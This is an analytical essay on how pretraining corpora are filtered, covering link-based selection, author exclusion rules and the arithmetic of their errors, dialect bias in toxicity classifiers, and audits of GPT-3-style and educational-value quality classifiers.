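### Links as a guide to useful prose

For prose, the closest comparisons use links. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on web pages from different parts of the link network and gave them 23 tests. Models trained on randomly chosen pages scored 39.8% on average. Choosing sites by a measure closely related to PageRank, which Google developed to rank sites by the importance of the sites that link to them, gave 39.6%. The most central sites by another link measure gave 39.2%, and the least central gave 40.5%. An even mix of well-connected and poorly connected sites, chosen by a third measure, gave 41.4%.

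The differences are small, and they don't support the idea that text from heavily linked sites is better for training. Text from poorly connected sites was particularly helpful on tests of factual knowledge. The least connected sites in the data include a writer's daily reflections, a dance-film company's site and material for a sex education workshop.

Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) simulated the crawl itself in *Craw4LLM* and found a larger disadvantage for selection by links. According to Ostendorff, models trained on pages from a crawler that followed link counts reached 69.5% of the performance of an ideal selection, compared with 78.1% for a random crawler and 95.3% for a crawler guided by a quality classifier.

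### Popularity as protection against spam

Defenders of popularity usually argue that it is easy to measure and keeps out spam. It is certainly easy to measure. Badoni and colleagues needed less than nine hours on graphics processors to calculate two measures for 13.9 million websites, and developers who use upvotes or stars get the judgements free.

The case for using links to limit spam is strongest at the crawling stage. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawler can get stuck in a network of junk pages, which may then make up 80% of what it collects, and that a crawl ten times larger would bring in more junk. Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank because spammers find it harder to raise the score with artificial links. The link experiments by Ostendorff and by Badoni and colleagues don't refute this argument, because they used pages that Common Crawl had already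 selected and so can't show how much spam an unranked crawl would have collected.

Ostendorff's simulations show that popularity is a poor guide to quality among the pages that remain. Visiting central sites first yielded between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as random order, depending on which of ten classifiers did the scoring. A crawler given each site's quality in advance would have found 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. He also found that about half of the variation in scores was between pages on the same site, so even an accurate rating of a site would be wrong for many of its pages.

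Ostendorff instead proposes fetching three pages from each site, scoring them, and crawling the best-scoring sites more fully. With a small budget, this found up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same shallow depth. An unknown site with good pages could then be selected even if no other site linked to it, provided the crawler had found its address. But the selection would depend on a classifier, and Ostendorff warns that the method could reduce the share of languages, regions and kinds of text that the classifier scores poorly.

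Upvotes offer less protection than the crawler's ranking does. Baack notes that Reddit struggled for years to moderate toxic communities, and that some of the links those communities shared have probably ended up in corpora built from upvoted pages. Marketers also try to raise their link scores. Burns describes a free tool that lets them look up the scores of about 18 million domains, compare themselves with competitors, and see whether their efforts to gain links are moving them up the crawler's queue.

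## Excluding whole authors, and how small errors add up

A developer could also filter authors by their record, keeping only writers whom readers had rewarded or dropping everything by an account that once posted abuse. Published reports describe few such rules, and no large developer is known to score authors when choosing pretraining text, but developers do exclude some types of account.

### Bots, deleted accounts and popular users

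The most common rule for excluding authors removes automated accounts. The developers of Meena, the Google chatbot described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), dropped every social media message whose author had "bot" in their username. This would also exclude people with usernames such as "botanist" or "Abbott". *PLATO-2* (2020), which presents a chatbot from Baidu, and *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which used 1.5 billion Reddit comments, describe removing known bots instead, which is less likely to exclude people. All three teams also removed every reply beneath a removed message, so a person's text could be excluded because of whom they had replied to.

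Bots can write a large part of a discussion site. *StarCoder* (2023), which presents a model for writing code, reports that filtering out GitHub users whose usernames contained words that suggest a bot removed 17% of the events in GitHub discussions and left 14.7% of the discussions empty. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, also excludes bots' comments and chat messages.

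Some datasets built for simulating people exclude more types of account. *HumanLLM* (2026) filtered out all Reddit posts from bots, moderators and deleted accounts. Moderators are often among a forum's most committed members, and people delete accounts for many reasons, including privacy. *SocioVerse* (2025) dropped any user whose posts, taken together, repeated too many words, treating such users as likely bots or advertisers. This filter might also exclude someone who posts the local tide times every morning.

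The clearest case of scoring authors for pretraining is in *YuLan* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model from Renmin University of China trained partly on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The researchers combined each user's upvotes, thanks, bookmarks and followers, and classed users above a threshold as high-quality. They then kept answers that had many upvotes and came from these users. They also required answers to have at least 200 characters, or 100 for high-quality users, which makes sense only if some answers by other users survived. So it is unclear whether a low score excluded users or only disadvantaged them. Such totals grow with time and activity, so a newcomer with one excellent answer would probably score badly. The effect on YuLan was limited, since question-and-answer sites supplied only 1.5% of its corpus.

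On other sites, developers usually use votes to filter individual documents. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, gives its users reputation points, but Zhu and colleagues used the scores of individual answers. They kept answers with a score of at least four, and no more than five answers per question. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) filtered questions from Stack Overflow, part of the same network, by the number of answers and by a model's judgement of how well question and answer matched.

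*Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, filtered by judging both documents and sources. Its developers dropped Reddit comments with fewer than three votes (upvotes minus downvotes), partly because low scores are more common deep in a thread, so the rule penalises some comments for their position. They also dropped posts that the author had deleted or a moderator had removed, and everything from 26,123 subreddits, Reddit's topical forums, that were banned or contained a lot of adult material. None of these papers describes removing everything a person wrote because a platform had banned that person.

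A developer filtering a general web crawl by author would often have no account names and might have to guess authorship from writing style. Wyss (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested programs that make such guesses and found no demographic bias when the true author was among the candidates. When the true author was missing, the programs tended to choose someone who shared the true author's gender, age group or native language. An author filter based on such guesses could therefore exclude one person's writing because of posts by someone demographically similar.

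### One flag and the author is out

The strictest author rule would exclude anyone with a single flagged document. Suppose an author has written n documents, all acceptable, and the filter's false positive rate is f. If errors are independent, the filter passes one document with probability 1 − f and all n with probability (1 − f)^n. The author is therefore excluded with probability:

1 − (1 − f)^n

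The percentages in this table are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Acceptable documents by the author | Chance of exclusion if f = 1% | Chance of exclusion if f = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A small difference between two groups' error rates can become a large difference in how much of their work is kept. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of one group's documents and 2% of another's, filtering by document keeps 99% and 98% of their acceptable text. If every author has 100 documents, the one-strike rule keeps 37% of the first group's authors and only 13% of the second's.

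Prolific authors are the most likely to be excluded, so the share of text lost is much larger than the share of authors lost. Suppose 990 people have written ten documents each and ten people have written 1,000 each, and none of the documents is objectionable. With a false positive rate of 1%, the rule excludes about 10% of the authors but 55% of the documents. Removing only the flagged documents would have removed 1%. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an active minority of users produces most of the web's content, so real corpora are probably uneven in a similar way.

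The same formula applies when the chatbot developers delete all replies to a removed message. A reply with seven messages above it survives only if the filter passes all eight. If the filter removes 5% of messages at random, about a third of such replies disappear.

The one-strike rule has the advantage of removing spam that the filter misses. If a filter recognises only a tenth of a spammer's posts, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 100 posts, and the rule then removes the rest. The rule also excludes many honest authors for the same reason, because the more an author posts, the more likely the filter is to flag at least one post by mistake.

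### A limit on the share of flagged documents

A developer can avoid much of this damage by excluding an author only when the filter flags more than a set share of their documents, such as 5%. If the filter flags 1% of an honest author's 1,000 documents and 30% of a spammer's, a 5% limit will separate them almost perfectly.

Exclusion is uncertain when an honest author's false-flag rate, f, is close to the limit. If errors are independent, the number of false flags among n documents follows a binomial distribution with mean nf and standard deviation √(nf(1 − f)). An author with 1,000 documents is excluded at 51 flags. If the filter wrongly flags 4% of the author's documents, the mean is 40 flags and the standard deviation about 6, so the author is excluded in about 5% of cases. At 6%, the mean is 60 and the author is excluded in about 90% of cases. These figures and those below are also calculated.

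| Acceptable documents by the author | Chance of exclusion if f = 1% | Chance of exclusion if f = 4% | Chance of exclusion if f = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 46% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 21% | 56% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 90% |

This rule is safer for prolific authors whose flag rate is below the limit than for occasional writers, because a single flag puts anyone with fewer than 20 documents above 5%. A developer could require a minimum number of documents before judging an author, but would then have to decide how to treat authors below that minimum.

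The same calculations apply to websites. Under a one-strike rule, even a filter that wrongly flags only one page in 1,000 would almost certainly exclude a harmless site of 10,000 pages. This is presumably why the rules for websites use percentage limits, such as China's 5% and the 0.5% that Okazaki and colleagues set for Japanese hosts. Dolma's developers likewise excluded any subreddit with more than 10% of its posts tagged as adult content.

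Many websites contain both acceptable and unacceptable pages. If a share b of the pages is unacceptable and the filter catches a share t of those, the share it flags is:

bt + (1 − b)f

Suppose two forums each have 3% unacceptable posts, and the filter catches all of them. On the first forum, it also wrongly flags 1% of the remaining posts, for a total of just under 4%. On the second, whose members write in a dialect that the filter handles badly, it wrongly flags 3% of the remaining posts, for a total of 5.9%. A 5% limit on flagged posts excludes only the second forum, although both have the same share of unacceptable posts. Even with a perfect filter, a site just over the limit would lose the roughly 95% of its text that is acceptable.

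### Measured error rates

The false positive rates in these examples are small compared with some that researchers have measured. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained two classifiers on tweets that paid online workers had labelled. One classified 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white users. The other classified 26.0% and 4.5% of non-abusive tweets in the two dialects as abusive. These rates are for single tweets, and a program inferred each tweet's dialect from its words.

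The labels were part of the problem. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues told some workers a tweet's likely dialect before asking whether the tweet could offend anyone. This lowered the average rating for tweets in African American English from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some tweets counted as correctly flagged may therefore have been harmless too.

The same paper has rare evidence on known authors, drawn from 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, about 1,300 tweets each. On average, the first classifier rated tweets by African American authors 20.0% likely to be offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors. Nobody checked which of these tweets were offensive, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the classifier made more errors on tweets by African American authors.

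Suppose these averages were flag rates and every author had exactly their group's average. A one-strike rule or a 5% limit would then exclude nearly everyone in both groups, while a 17% limit would exclude more than 99% of the African American authors and fewer than 1% of the white ones. Real authors vary a great deal, so the actual division would be much less stark, but a share limit can still turn a moderate difference in flag rates into a large difference in exclusion rates.

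Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed for friendly or neutral use. They turned tweets by non-binary users into 109 templates and filled in different slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting texts harmful if the author belonged to the group named by the slur, but 82.4% harmful if an outsider had written the same texts.

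On posts by group members, none of the five classifiers and language models tested had a precision above 0.4, meaning that at least six in ten of the posts each one flagged as harmful were harmless. When the wording showed that the author belonged to the group, precision was 0.04 for Detoxify and 0.08 for Perspective, two widely used toxicity classifiers. Across all posts by group members, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful ones with a precision of 0.18, which implies that it also flagged roughly 80% of the harmless ones.

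Dorn and colleagues chose only tweets that contained a slur and that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, so that error rate doesn't apply to everything these authors write. But when a filter excludes whole authors, errors on a few posts can remove all of an author's posts. If one post in 100 contains a reclaimed slur, and a filter wrongly flags 80% of those posts and nothing else, its overall false positive rate is 0.8%. The one-strike rule would still exclude 55% of such authors with 100 posts.

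The study also suggests that information about authors is better used to interpret their posts, since the same sentence can be harmless from one person and abusive from another. But telling the language models that a group member had written the post helped only a little. Adding worked examples improved two of the three models more, though most of their flags were still wrong.

Newer tests have had mixed results. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran a popular toxicity classifier on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The African American English tweets had an average score of 0.279, compared with 0.148 for the others, and the classifier flagged more of them at almost every cutoff. Ghimire calls these flags false positives but assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so the true error rates are unknown.

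In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four current language models identical sentences about seven groups, changing only the group's name. Differences between groups in how often the models wrongly flagged sentences largely disappeared. The differences that remained in the full test came from reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups. This is evidence about whom a sentence mentions, not who wrote it, and the sentences didn't vary in dialect.

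Smaller gaps matter too. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested a 2019 OpenAI program for detecting machine-written text, the kind of tool a developer might use to find bots. They ran it on one post from each of about 60,000 Reddit users. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut all posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. A few of the flagged posts may really have been machine-written, and not everyone on the autism forums is autistic.

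If all the flags were errors, and every author had 100 posts and the average flag rate for their group, a one-strike rule would exclude 85% of the authors from the autism forums and 78% of the others. That would leave 15% of the first group and 22% of the second, so a gap of 0.4 percentage points in the flag rate for single posts would make the share of authors remaining about a third smaller for the autism forums.

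### When errors aren't independent

All these calculations assume that errors are independent and that authors in a group share the same error rate. But a filter that wrongly flags a document because of its author's dialect, favourite subject or signature will probably flag that author's other documents too. This reduces the number of people a one-strike rule wrongly excludes, because more of the false flags fall on people it has already excluded. If half of all authors have a false positive rate of 0.1% and the other half 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but with 100 documents each, the rule excludes 47% of authors instead of 63%. It excludes 85% of the group with the higher rate and 10% of the group with the lower rate.

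A share limit can exclude more authors when false positives are concentrated among a few of them. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of each author's documents, a 5% limit excludes almost no one with 1,000 documents. If it instead wrongly flags 10% of the documents by a tenth of the authors and none by the rest, the average rate is the same, but the limit excludes nearly all of that tenth. The average false positive rate is therefore a poor guide to how many authors a rule will exclude, and an auditor needs to know how the rate varies between authors.

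Clustering also affects websites. A filter might wrongly flag a community's posts 6% of the time. If the community has its own forum with 1,000 posts, a 5% limit on flagged posts excludes the forum in about 90% of cases. If the same posts make up a tenth of a general forum where the filter flags 1% of everything else, the average flag rate is 1.5% and the whole forum is kept. Such a rule could therefore be hardest on communities with their own sites.

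A developer might try to reduce errors by requiring two filters to flag a document. If each wrongly flags 2% of documents and their errors are independent, both wrongly flag only about 0.04%, and the one-strike rule excludes 4% of honest authors with 100 documents instead of 87%. But filters often make the same mistakes. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found that classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets tended to flag African American English more often than standard American English.

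Wang and Song found that all four of their models were wrong about the same sentence 9.5 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors concerned abuse of individuals, which the models classified as hate speech, contrary to the test's labels. If two filters shared false positives at 9.5 times the rate expected by chance, requiring them to agree would still exclude 32% of honest authors with 100 documents. This is only an illustration, because the measured ratio is for four models and includes missed hate speech.

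How much a second filter helps therefore depends on which two the developer combines. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which screen what a finished model receives or writes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, one filter, a blocklist of sexual terms, scored about 0.5 with two of the guardrails, while the other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. Two filters that agree weakly share fewer flags, but together they will also miss more of the text that either was meant to catch.

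## Quality classifiers trained on reputable text

A quality classifier trained on reputable text scores each document in a crawl by its resemblance to a few trusted sources. It can therefore exclude work by writers who have no reputation, good or bad, because their subjects or style differ from those of the trusted sources.

### How GPT-3's filter worked

The best-known example is the filter OpenAI built for GPT-3. It is no longer typical, but later developers copied its design, and two large audits tested replicas of it.

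As *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains, the developers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to tell trusted text (Wikipedia, books and WebText's upvoted pages) from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The model gives each word a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights in a document to get a total z, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

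score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The classifier raises a page's score for words that are more common in the trusted text and lowers it for words that are more common in the random pages. Its training data has no labels for accuracy, clarity or originality. If "parliament" appears mostly in the trusted text and "kitchen" mostly in the random pages, those words will raise the score of an article on parliamentary procedure and lower the score of one on fitting a kitchen, however good either article is.

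With perfect training on equal amounts of both kinds of text, the score of a document x depends on two frequencies, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025):

score = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A document's score is p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) is how common such documents are in the trusted text and q(x) is how common they are in the random pages. If travel diaries make up 1% of the trusted text and 4% of the random pages, a travel diary scores 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. If commentaries on court rulings make up 0.1% of the trusted text and 0.01% of the random pages, a commentary scores about 0.91, even though the trusted text contains ten times as many diaries.

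GPT-3's developers didn't set a fixed cutoff. For each document, their program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small numbers and occasionally a large one, and kept the document if the number was greater than 1 − score. With the setting they chose, the chance of keeping a document with score s works out as:

(2 − s)^(−9)

A document that scores 0.99 has a 91% chance of being kept. The chance falls to 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0. The developers wanted to let a few unusual documents through, but documents in the middle of the scale were almost as likely to be removed as those at the bottom.

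"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, describes reducing 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of the original, although deduplication may account for part of the reduction. The training mix also favored the trusted sources. Filtered web pages made up 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the mix. The average token of web text appeared 0.44 times during training, compared with 3.4 times for Wikipedia.

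Later developers changed the good examples used to train the classifier and the cutoff for keeping text. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, used only upvoted web pages as good examples and set the cutoff to yield the desired amount of text. Meta filtered data for its first Llama model with a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. *RedPajama* (2024), an open imitation of Llama's corpus, set its cutoff to match the number of tokens Meta had reported.

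### School newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues used American school newspapers to study whose writing such a filter favours, because the papers provide one kind of text from many different places. They collected 1.95 million articles from 2,483 schools that used the same website template. They then kept only articles from 2010 to 2019 and high schools with at least 100 articles, which left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools.

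OpenAI hadn't released the quality classifier it used for GPT-3, so Gururangan et al. (2022) trained a replica on equal amounts of trusted text and Common Crawl pages. The trusted text came in equal parts from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and a collection of books. The replica classified 91.7% of new documents from these two groups correctly.

School articles generally scored lower than professional news. An interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, and a report on football player Colin Kaepernick's Nike advertisement scored 0.99. Under GPT-3's rule, the interview would have had a 0.2% chance of being kept and the report a 91% chance.

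Subject and style both affected the classifier's scores. In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Each doubling of an article's length added about 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

Gururangan and colleagues then averaged the scores for each school and compared them with official data on 968 of the schools and their surroundings. The table gives the statistically significant differences, each with the other characteristics held constant.

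| Characteristic | Difference in a school's average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 points |
| All local adults have a degree instead of none | +5.9 points |
| Each doubling of local home values | +1.0 point |
| Each doubling of the number of students | +0.6 points |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is modest, but by these figures, together they could put two schools' newspapers about 13 points apart. The higher-scoring school would have 2,000 students and be in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The lower-scoring school would have 250 students and be in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

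Together, the characteristics explain only 14% of the variation between schools (R² = 0.14), so a newspaper's score depends mostly on other things. It is also hard to tell which characteristic matters, because rural, poorer and more Republican places overlap too much in these data to separate their effects. When Gururangan and colleagues added the students' race to the analysis, home values were no longer significant. The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect, while a larger share of Asian students was associated with higher scores. When they instead added the 2016 Republican vote, it had a strong negative effect, and neither rural location nor home values remained significant.

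The study reports the average document score for each source instead of the removal rate. Under GPT-3's rule, almost all the documents that survive have high scores, so two newspapers with the same average could lose very different amounts of text. The study's social data also describe the area around each school, not the students who wrote the articles.

### Reliable news, exam essays and prize-winning books

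A low score might still be fair if the classifier measured something people recognise as quality. Gururangan and colleagues tested whether it does, using three kinds of writing that people had already judged.

The first test compared the classifier's scores for 9,900 news articles from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as highly factual with its scores for 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference (p = 0.085). With so many articles, the test should have detected a gap of about two percentage points between the two distributions, so any real difference must be very small. One article with false claims about Covid scored 0.98.

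They also scored 12,100 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers. The classifier's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12). Topic and mark together explained 71% of the variation in the scores, nearly all of it due to topic. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 0.74 on average, compared with 0.05 for essays on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide. GPT-3's rule would be about 50 times as likely to keep a document scoring 0.74 as one scoring 0.05.

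Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower even than amateur fan fiction.

GPT-3's filter kept so little text that it had to select among decent pages as well as remove junk, and these tests suggest that it selected largely by subject. OpenAI could reply that it built the filter to remove junk, not to grade essays or judge poems. That would be a good defence if the filter had removed only the worst pages.

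The filter also does little to remove abusive text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters based on similarity to trusted text. The filters removed between 11.2% and 44.6% of the mentions of named people and other entities, but left in most of the sentences that toxicity classifiers had flagged.

### Ten filters and 10.3 million websites

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a much broader range of writers than school newspapers, which are an unusual kind of text. It uses the "about" pages on which many websites describe their owners. Lucy and colleagues found 10.3 million sites with such pages in Common Crawl's archives from 2020 to 2023, took one other page at random from each, and ran ten filters on that page. They used programs to extract the owner's interests, location and, for individuals, occupation or other social role from the "about" page. The audit tests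 how filters judge documents and groups the results by source and author.

Five of the ten filters compare a page with trusted text. Four of these are classifiers like GPT-3's with different sets of good examples, and the fifth measures how predictable a page is to a small language model trained on Wikipedia, a method from *CCNet* (2019). A sixth filter applies simple rules on length, repetition and symbols. The other four are language identifiers, which estimate whether a page is in English.

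Developers apply these filters more or less strictly, so Lucy and colleagues simulated a strict version that keeps only the top tenth of pages and a mild one that removes only the bottom tenth. A classifier that was neutral between occupations would keep about 10% of each occupation's pages in the strict version and remove about 10% in the mild one. The actual figures depend heavily on the trusted text.

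| Trusted text | Roles with most pages kept by the strict version | Roles with most pages removed by the mild version |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, upvoted pages and books | Correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | Home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |
| Upvoted pages | Game developer 43%, game designer 39% | Home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | Quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
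| Wikipedia | Laureate 35%, soprano 33% | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |

The classifier trained on upvoted pages favours game developers, whose field is popular on Reddit, while the one trained on Wikipedia favours people who might have a Wikipedia article. For the copy of GPT-3's classifier, the retention ratio is about 3.8 for correspondents under the strict version and about 0.74 for home inspectors under the mild version.

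The same pattern holds across topics. The strict version of GPT-3's classifier kept 27% of pages from sites about news and media and 24% from sites about film. The mild version removed 21% of pages from sites about homes and 18% from sites about cleaning services. Among pages from personal blogs, 16% scored in the top tenth and 16% in the bottom tenth, a split that an average score would hide.

Some of these losses may do little harm, since many estate agents' pages are advertisements that a developer might be glad to lose. But Lucy and colleagues also found that, in occupations that already scored well, pages that used more of the occupation's own vocabulary scored even higher. In the lowest-scoring occupations, such pages scored no better than others and sometimes worse. A home inspector's page therefore gains nothing from describing inspections in detail, although that detail is probably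 the most useful thing a model could learn from the site.

More prestigious occupations also tended to score higher. Across the 462 roles for which Lucy and colleagues had prestige ratings, the correlation between prestige and score was 0.22 for the copy of GPT-3's classifier and ranged from 0.17 to 0.23 across all five filters based on trusted text. A correlation of 0.22 means prestige accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores. The ratings come from American surveys, so they may not reflect how people elsewhere regard these jobs. None of the four classifiers showed a significant link between score and salary.

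### Results that went against expectation

The strict version of GPT-3's classifier kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations' pages. The simple rules also removed a smaller share of individuals' pages, 25.9% compared with 28.3%. Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favour organisations, because they can afford editors and tend to write more formally.

Organisations' pages scored lower than individuals' partly because organisations run most of the online shops and product catalogues, which score badly. But individuals' pages also scored higher within 46 of the 50 topics. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and to contain fewer ordinary English words. Only the classifier trained on pages cited by Wikipedia usually scored organisations higher within the same topic. So these filters don't simply favour institutions over private people, even though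 the trusted text they are trained on comes mostly from professional publishers and an encyclopedia.

National income made no clear difference either. For three of the filters, pages from countries with a larger gross domestic product did slightly worse or better, but the relationship disappeared when Lucy and colleagues left out China, which has a very large economy and whose pages scored low on many filters.

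Pages from Asia scored lower on several filters, but the reasons differ between quality classifiers and language identifiers. Much of the gap on quality classifiers comes from subject matter. In Eastern Asia, 29.2% of websites belong to a single low-scoring topic, made up largely of manufacturers and equipment suppliers. Lucy and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of location with topic, page length and type of owner held constant. When their estimates for continent and for English-speaking countries are combined, American sites score between 0.16 standard deviations lower and 0.04 higher than similar Asian sites on the four quality classifiers, and between 0.10 and 0.22 higher on the four language identifiers.

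These differences in average scores are small, but a filter acts on pages with extreme scores. One of the language identifiers, CLD2, removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe, before any adjustment for topic.

### When English isn't recognised as English

Language identification, which caused most of the early loss in RefinedWeb, also relies on trusted text. The most widely used identifier, fastText, was trained on Wikipedia, Tatoeba (a collection of example sentences), and SETimes news articles, according to *CCNet*. A page gets a lower score if it doesn't look enough like the English in those sources.

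Lucy and colleagues read some of the paragraphs that the identifiers had classified as non-English and found two main causes. Some paragraphs were in English but contained many names of products, people or places from countries where English isn't the main language. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or gave the same information in two, such as English and Chinese. Developers usually apply the identifier to whole pages, so the English half of a bilingual page can be removed with the rest.

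A developer building an English corpus has good reason to remove Chinese paragraphs. Removing the English paragraphs beside them is collateral exclusion, as is rejecting pages because they contain unfamiliar names. This mostly affects people who write in English for an international audience but live outside English-speaking countries.

The simulation's cutoff for fastText is close to one used in practice. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages meant a cutoff of 0.68, and FineWeb's developers used 0.65, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a corpus derived from FineWeb. The audit probably understates the total loss, because Lucy and colleagues had already left out every page that fastText scored at 0.5 or less, including English pages it had misjudged more badly.

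Some rejected pages have little value for training a text model. Fashion and shopping sites lost the most under fastText, and many of their pages were lists of product names that had accompanied photographs. Lighting designers and cinematographers also lost more pages than most, presumably for a similar reason.

### What current classifiers reward

Most developers no longer use GPT-3's mix of trusted text, but they still train small classifiers to imitate a standard taken from elsewhere. FineWeb-Edu's developers used Llama-3-70B to rate the educational value of sample pages from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings. *GneissWeb* reports that keeping only pages with a score of at least 3 reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion.

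DCLM, a public project for comparing ways to build a corpus, uses a classifier closer to GPT-3's. Its training examples of good text are mostly conversations with GPT-4, and the rest are answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers both change what a corpus is about. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics, such as health and fashion, and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. A search for the best mix for MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, called for far more science and technology, followed by history and health, and for more academic writing. FineWeb-Edu's classifier shifted the mix in much the same direction, while DCLM's had a stronger effect on formats.

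Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, which shows the effect of style separately from that of content. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas they examined. Average scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose by 0.41 and 0.43. Some of the rewritten pages may have been clearer, but the facts in them were supposed to stay the same, so a writer who knows the subject but not the style is at a disadvantage.

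The ratings that the classifiers learn from cause some of the trouble. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students each rate 100 pages using the same instructions as a Llama model, and the students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

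These audits sort text by subject and style and don't identify the writers, although *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 filters, including quality classifiers, on African American English. A study like *AboutMe* for FineWeb-Edu's classifier would show whether the home inspectors and quilters do any better when text is scored for educational value. The classifier might well accept a quilter's instructions but probably not a quilter's diary.

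Educational scoring is still in use. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a classifier that rates how suitable a page is for primary and grade school teaching. In later phases of training, the developers kept only the top-scoring 50% of the text, then the top 35%. Writing for adults that has no classroom use, such as divorce advice or a trade union's newsletter, would presumably score low.

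Other developers apply the scores more cautiously. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, describes ranking pages within each topic instead of across the whole corpus, so an article about fashion is ranked against other fashion articles and not against physics lectures. The developers dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of pages in each topic and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. Differences in style within a topic still affect the ranking, and repetition increases their effect.

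### The case for higher benchmark scores

Models trained on the filtered text usually do better on tests, which gives developers a strong reply to these criticisms. Wettig and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens each, selecting each model's tokens in a different way from the same cleaned crawl. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

| Test | No quality classifier | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
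|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30.3 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 62.2 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 34.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag (how a situation continues) | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 71.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 49.9 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Average of all nine tests | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |

The benefit extends beyond English. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports consistent gains when an existing model continued training on Romanian text with high educational scores instead of unfiltered text.

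FineWeb-Edu's classifier produced its largest gains in school subjects, while scores on three tests of everyday knowledge fell slightly. Differences of one or two points could be chance, and scores on two other tests of common sense rose. But the pattern fits what the classifier removes. Wettig and colleagues found that the best mix of topics for HellaSwag had more pages on homes, hobbies, fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials. *AboutMe* found that older classifiers removed many pages from sites about homes and fashion.

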